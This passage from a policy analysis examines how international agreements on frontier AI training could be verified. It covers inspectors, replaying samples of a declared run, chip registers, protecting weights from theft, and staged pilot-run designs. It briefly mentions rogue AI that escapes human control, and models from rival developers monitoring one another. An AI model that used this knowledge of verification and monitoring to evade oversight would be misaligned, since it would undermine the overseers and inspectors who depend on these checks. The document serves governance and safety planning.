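After a developer declares a run, inspectors must check that the declaration is true. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four sources of evidence: human auditors, software that keeps hard-to-falsify records, hardware that reports its own activity, and legally protected whistleblowers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. States can use some, such as satellites, without anyone's permission. Others require the inspected state to let people in, or agreements about the chips themselves.

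Koopmanschap and Barten rate search methods by the size of site at which the methods fail, not by how ready they are to use, so the last column below is a rough judgement based on several sources.

| Method | Proposals that include it, out of eight | How ready it is in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of where chips are | 7 | Partly: researchers have traced 78% of chips to an owner |
| Inspectors on site | 7 | Familiar from nuclear inspection, but AI companies have so far admitted only invited evaluators |
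| Satellite images | 6 | In use, and reliable for large sites that nobody is hiding |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 | Needs laws more than new technology |
| Monitoring built into chips | 4 | In development |
| Repeating parts of a declared run | 3 | Designs and early research |

Repeating parts of a run would give the most direct evidence of what the developer did. The developer divides the run into short segments and records each one. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of every record before it knows which ones they will choose, so it cannot alter a record later without changing the fingerprint. The inspectors pick segments at random, repeat the calculations and compare the results with the records. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar design, in which devices on the data centre's network capture the evidence and inspectors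 examine it on computers with no outside connection.

Inspectors can save computing by checking a random sample of the records. If 1% of the records were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). Suppose the pilot's 290 days consist of 100,000 segments of about four minutes each. Repeating 300 of them would take 0.3% of the run's computing, or 900 H100s for the same 290 days. Five runs would need 4,500 H100s, a small difference for developers that can assemble 300,000.

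Other checks are less intrusive but give inspectors less information. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) investigates whether the electric current a chip draws matches a reference for the work its owner has declared. Inspectors could learn something useful from this comparison without seeing the developer's data, but they would need a trustworthy reference and would have to decide what a reported mismatch means.

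A finished model's weights can also contain evidence of the chips used to make it. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that the published weights of six recent models contain numerical patterns matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China. The patterns come from the models' starting values, so they are evidence, but not proof, that Blackwell chips also did the training. The method requires the finished weights, so it might help at a gate, where evaluators have them anyway, but it would come too late to stop the run that produced them.

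No government could rely on automatic checks today. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology for data centres would take one or two years to get ready. IFP recommends hardware testbeds, prize competitions and building a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that much work remains. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, so an agreement signed soon would depend heavily on human inspection.

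### How many inspectors one run needs

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders work inside them. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

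Six people can learn a lot about a company's models and safety practices, but they cannot also count chips, read power meters and watch the doors around the clock. Keeping one post occupied for all 168 hours of a week takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. If a run at the new level needs ten such posts, that takes 50 people. Another 25 on site examine code and training records and test the model. A central team of 25 designs the tests and analyses the results, and can serve several runs at once. A single run then needs 100 people, and five runs need 400, with 75 on site at each run and 25 in the shared central team.

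| Yardstick | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Six evaluators per developer, as at Anthropic | 6 | 30 |
| Round-the-clock supervision, on the assumptions above | 100 | 400 |
| 300 inspectors per site, as in the 1946 estimate | 300 | 1,500 |

The 1946 estimate was for a plant operated by a state, with foreign inspectors looking for cheating. Barnard and colleagues expected the need for formal inspection to be much smaller under an international operator, because staff from many countries would see what was happening as they worked. A pilot that a consortium actually operates might therefore need fewer than 100 dedicated inspectors. Five national runs in states that distrust one another could need more than 400.

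The saving is temporary. When the four followers start, they need 300 people on site, and if the next pilot starts on the same day, it needs 75 more plus the central team, which brings the total back to 400. Even during the first exclusive window, some inspectors must watch the followers' runs at the old level. A series of pilots saves staff in the long run only if a clean pilot justifies lighter checks on the followers, or if the followers accept the approved weights and give up their own runs. Lighter checks would be risky because models from different developers can behave very differently.

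Finding the specialists may be harder than paying for them. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. In the example, 50 inspectors would need comparable skills for one run and 150 for five. If the world had 5,000 such people, that would be 1% or 3% of them, and AI companies would also be trying to hire them. The consultants' worry about dull police work applies here too. A consortium could offer its inspectors a place on the world's most advanced training run, while an agency that only audited five companies would have less to attract them.

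Developers doing parallel runs could make up for some of this by publishing more. If they made all their research public, as the AI Futures Project wants, university researchers and rival companies would do some of the inspectors' reading. Someone would still have to check that the chips were running the published method.

### Guarding the weights

Theft could undo either arrangement, because someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need a training run that inspectors could find. *Introducing Plan A* proposes limiting the bandwidth of data centres' outside connections so that sending out a model's weights would take decades. Guards would also search people for storage devices as they entered and left.

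That defence suits a pilot especially well. A model with 2 trillion two-byte weights takes up 4 terabytes. To make copying it take at least ten years, the operator must limit outgoing traffic to about 13 kilobytes per second, which is enough for a few dozen evaluators reading the model's answers as text. A company that serves a million customers at once, each receiving 100 bytes per second, sends out as much data as the whole model contains every 11 hours, so it needs other defences that can distinguish answers from stolen weights.

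However, the pilot has this advantage because it has no customers, not because it is the only run. The parties could require all five parallel runs to stay behind equally narrow connections until their models pass an evaluation. A pilot also loses this protection when the parties release its model or send the approved weights to the followers.

The risk of theft also rises with the number of sites. If each site independently had a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft from five sites would be about 23%. A consortium could spend more on guarding its single site, but every spy service interested in the new compute level would also concentrate on it. Even if this attention doubled the pilot's risk to 10%, theft would be less than half as likely as with five sites.

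A theft would do more harm after a pilot run than after parallel runs, though. Whoever stole the pilot's weights would have a model that the followers had promised not to match yet. In a parallel step, the thief would gain only what several developers already had or soon would have. The parties should decide beforehand what happens to the exclusive window if the weights leak. Letting the followers train at the new level immediately would restore the balance between states, but it could be a terrible idea if the evaluators had just found the stolen model to be dangerous.

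With a single pilot, a fire, sabotage or corrupted training data at one site would delay everyone, and hidden tampering could spread to all the followers through the approved weights. Five sites would give some protection, but it would be limited because they would depend on many of the same suppliers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that an American national project built with existing components could have Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices deep inside its data centres, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. Concentrated chip-making helps inspectors track chips, but it also gives attackers a way to reach several developers at once.

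Barnard and colleagues dealt with a related danger by spreading the authority's plants and stockpiles among many states. They didn't expect guards to stop a government from seizing the plants on its own soil, but other states would have similar plants and could respond. Doing the same for AI would mean keeping complete weights in several countries. Each copy would reassure its host but also give thieves another target. Unlike the theft of an enrichment plant, the theft of weights could go unnoticed, because copying them leaves the original in place.

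Inspection adds to the risk of theft because it brings more people close to the models. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposal. Separating the inspectors' jobs would help, since those who count chips, read meters and watch doors never need access to the weights. In the staffing example, this would keep half of the pilot's 100 inspectors away from its model, leaving 50 who might leak it. With five parallel runs, 150 people would have access to at least one model.

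## Designs between the two, compared on one example

The parties could let two supervised runs go first instead of one, or stagger the starts of all five developers. Both designs are meant to keep some of a pilot's caution without making the others wait as long or leaving one body alone at the new compute level. How well they work depends largely on how many runs have started when the first test results arrive.

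### Five ways to mix the arrangements

The parties could supervise two or three pilots at once, each with different data or methods. If two models have the same dangerous ability, the ability probably comes with the compute level. If only one has it, its developer's methods are the likelier cause. But the teams may race each other. Bostrom would let foreign governments, even rivals, buy shares in an AI company, up to perhaps 20% per country. If each pilot's owners held a stake in the other pilot, they would lose less by finishing second.

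A single pilot could also rotate among states. With three states and seven steps, one state would get three turns and the others two. This spreads the advantage of going first, but developer E has only 60,000 H100s, so its state would have to borrow chips or use a shared site for its turns. Rotation also makes the results harder to interpret. If the second pilot behaves worse than the first, the cause could be the higher compute level or the new operator's methods. A state also has less reason to stay in the agreement after its last turn.

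With staggered starts, developers begin at fixed intervals, say a month apart, whether or not the earlier runs have passed any tests. Later starters learn only what earlier ones disclose. Staggered starts would require developers to share at least the expected start and end dates of training, which *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists among the things a company could share before a run. *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that outsiders learn much more from using a model directly than from test results, but later starters have no finished model to use until the first run ends.

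Under a joint base model, a consortium does the pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and each state then adapts its own copy through further training. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* favours pooled pretraining because companies in the member states could concentrate on adaptation and applications instead of each paying for the same foundation. Suppose the base took 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP and each of the five developers added 5 × 10^26. Each finished model would stay within the ceiling, and all five together would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a third of what five separate runs would need. But a flaw in the base would carry over to all five models, and adaptation can add new dangers, so evaluators would have to test the base and every version made from it.

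The parties could also take parallel steps at low compute levels and switch to a single pilot above a set level. If they began at 10^24 FLOP, the first few steps would only return to sizes that developers had trained before the halt, so a pilot would reveal little. If the switch came at 10^26 FLOP and the compute ceiling tripled at each step, four of the seven steps would be parallel and three would have pilots. At six months for a parallel step and a year for a pilot and the runs that follow it, the series would take five years, compared with three and a half if every step were parallel and seven if every step had a pilot. The parties would have to keep lowering the switch level as methods improved.

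### The proposals that come closest

Yoshua Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) proposes a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments. Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, wants them to build AI that can defend against rogue AI, meaning systems that have escaped human control or that someone has turned against humanity. The laboratories' rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and might pool the laboratories' computing power. The laboratories would share their progress with each other but keep much of it from the public, so that attackers could not design around the defences.

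Bengio wants several laboratories so that there is no single point of failure. If one of them created a rogue AI, or its country stopped being a democracy, the others would have systems of similar strength to oppose it. A pilot is meant to reveal a danger before other developers repeat it, whereas this network is meant to survive a danger that has already emerged. The network protects well against one laboratory's mistake, but it could fail against a hazard common to all of them. The systems meant to restrain the rogue AI might have the same fault, and this is more likely if the laboratories share methods.

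Bengio also co-wrote the *Blueprint*, which proposes many small exploratory projects and "a few, but diverse" large ones that would train the biggest and most secure models. This resembles running several pilots with different methods, but neither proposal sets an order among the large runs or requires anyone to wait for their results.

The allied project in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* begins with a pilot. The United States and its allies would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster, and train one frontier model on it, with tests before, during and after training. If that went well, they would repeat the process with each new generation of chips, every one or two years, and later bring the remaining private and national projects into the allied project. Belfield would not ban other developers from training, but the project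 would get the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively for a time, and pass them on to licensed bodies in member states when it moved to the next generation.

This would create something like an exclusive window without followers having to promise to wait, because they would lack the chips to do anything else. But Belfield's first run is a pilot only in the sense of a trial project, meant mainly to show feasibility, and other developers go on training in the meantime. The later phases lead towards a near-monopoly among the allies. China would stay outside because of the risk of espionage, though the project could share redacted risk assessments to reassure it. If C and D were Chinese, the arrangement would cover only three of the five developers.

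Belfield also describes a version that resembles a joint base model. The project could send the trained weights to a licensed body in each member state, much as an enrichment plant supplies fuel to power stations. Each body would adapt the weights and offer access to local users. Inspectors would have to watch for illicit copies and for adaptations that gave the model dangerous abilities.

A strategy published in 2026 would gather most of the world's frontier computing into a few sites under an international organisation. It would ban AI research above a compute threshold everywhere else and lower the threshold as methods improved. A minority of members, perhaps 30% acting together, could switch the computers off remotely. If the three states in the example were the only members, any one of them could do this, but with 30 members it would take nine. As a last resort, a state with the means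 could destroy a site with missiles, so the strategy would put the sites far from cities.

Under this design, states would use the organisation's models but never train their own at the frontier, so it is a monopoly, though one with a broad right to stop it. The shared sites would still suit a pilot, since followers would struggle to start a secret run on chips that other states can switch off. The missiles are a much worse idea, because a government would be most tempted to use them when it trusted the others least, and the target might have nuclear weapons.

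### Four designs on one calendar

Suppose the five developers are moving from 10^27 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Assume that each model takes four months to train and two months to evaluate, that all five developers have enough chips, and that evaluators can test each model as soon as it is finished. Each four-month run would take about 710,000 H100s, instead of the 300,000 needed for the 290-day runs used so far. Four months is within the two-to-nine-month range that Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes for training runs.

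In a parallel step, all five developers start together and finish after six months. With monthly starts, the fifth developer starts after four months and finishes after ten. With a single six-month pilot, the other four developers start when it ends and finish after 12 months. With two simultaneous pilots, the other three also finish after 12 months.

| | Parallel step | Monthly starts | One pilot | Two pilots |
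|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most runs training at once before the first test results | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Models fully tested before all five developers may train | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Last developer finishes after | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Who holds a model of the new size meanwhile | All five from month 4 | One for a month, then one more each month | One for six months | Two for six months |
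| Sites under full inspection | 5 | Rises to 5 | 1, then 4 | 2, then 3 |

Monthly starts work poorly in this example. The first test results arrive after six months, when all five runs have started and three have finished training. A bad result could still stop the last two, which would have one and two months of training left. If each run started only after the previous one's results arrived, the starts would be six months apart and the last developer would finish after 30 months.

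A better ten-month design runs one pilot first and starts the four followers as soon as the pilot finishes training, without waiting for its evaluation. Only one run takes place in the first four months. When the pilot's results arrive, the followers are halfway through training, and the parties can still stop them. Each follower has used about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then, which is closer to the old level than to the new one. Three of the followers finish one to three months later than they would with monthly starts, which seems a small drawback.

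A joint base model would be faster than a pilot with separate follower runs. With the division of FLOP described above, pretraining and adaptation together still take four months, but there are two rounds of evaluation, so all five adapted models are ready after eight months. During the first round, only the consortium has a model close to the new size.

All four designs in the table need the same total amount of inspection, because each of the five runs needs six months of it, but they differ in how many inspectors they need at once. Under the earlier staffing assumptions, the peak is 400 inspectors for a parallel step, 325 for a single pilot and its followers, and 250 for two pilots and their followers. Two pilots therefore spread the work most evenly, unless the next step's pilots start before the followers have finished.

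### If the hazard is common or run-specific

For a common hazard, one pilot is safer than two if the tests are good. A second pilot gives evaluators another chance to find the hazard, but it could also cause an accident. With the earlier numbers for well-contained pilots and tests that find the hazard 80% of the time, the chance of at least one accident is 3.9% with one pilot and 4.6% with two. If each pilot's tests find the hazard only half the time, the chance is 6.0% with one pilot and 5.6% with two, so two are slightly safer. The risks are equal at a detection rate of about 65%. The comparison assumes that the two sets of tests miss different things, which is less likely if the same firm runs both. On these numbers, a second pilot never reduces the risk if the pilots are no better contained than ordinary runs.

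A second pilot is more useful when hazards are specific to each run. Suppose each pilot has a 20% chance of failing its tests because of its own developer's mistakes. With one pilot, there is a 20% chance that the parties will need another before anyone may follow, in which case the last developer finishes after 18 months instead of 12. With two pilots, the chance that both fail is 4%.

Exactly one of the two pilots fails 32% of the time, though, and the parties then have to decide whether one pass is enough. They should settle this before the pilots start, because afterwards each state will argue for whichever answer suits its own developer.

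Two pilots could also help supervise each other. Under the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A*, AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything a model does. A single pilot would have only weaker models to watch it, while each of two pilots could be watched by an equally capable model. Again, this works better if the two don't have the same fault.

If the danger is entirely specific to each run and developers cannot learn from one another's mistakes, a parallel step is best, because it is no riskier overall and takes half the time.

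### If enforcement is strong or weak

Strong enforcement favours a single pilot, because the parties can then rely on the followers to wait. The weaker the enforcement, the stronger the case for designs that leave fewer states without a run of their own. If A is the only pilot, two of the three states have no run, and if A and C are both pilots, only E's state has none. Adding a third pilot at E gives every state a run and leaves only B and D as followers, whose own governments can make them wait without foreign inspectors. Those governments might let them train early, but they would gain less by doing so because they would already have a run at the new level. Three pilots could therefore suit states that deeply distrust one another, although three untested runs are not much better than five.

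No developer has to wait in a parallel step, so it needs the least enforcement at the start, but it may need much more later. If evaluators find something dangerous in the first model they test, the parties must get four other developers to lock away models they have just spent four months and a great deal of money training. After a failed pilot, the parties only have to withhold permission for runs that have not begun. An agreement too weak to stop a follower from starting early is probably also too weak to make a developer give up a finished model.

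### If evaluation is short or long

Longer evaluations delay designs with pilots the most, because the followers wait for the pilot evaluation and then go through their own. If each evaluation takes e months, the last developer finishes after 4 + e months in a parallel step, 8 + e months with monthly starts, and 8 + 2e months with one or two pilots.

| Length of each evaluation | Parallel step | Monthly starts | One or two pilots |
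|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 4.5 months | 8.5 months | 9 months |
| Two months | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| Six months | 10 months | 14 months | 20 months |

With two-week evaluations, a pilot takes only half a month longer than monthly starts, and the parties get a full set of results before anyone else starts training. Short evaluations therefore strengthen the case for a pilot, provided they are good enough to find problems.

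With six-month evaluations, a parallel step finishes ten months sooner than a pilot and its followers. But the parties would probably choose such long evaluations because they feared a danger that was slow to appear, and a parallel step would leave them with five models that might pose it. They could again let the followers start when the pilot finishes training, which brings the total down to 14 months. The followers would then finish training two months before the pilot's results arrived. The parties could keep the new models locked away until then, but that would not protect against dangers that appear during training.
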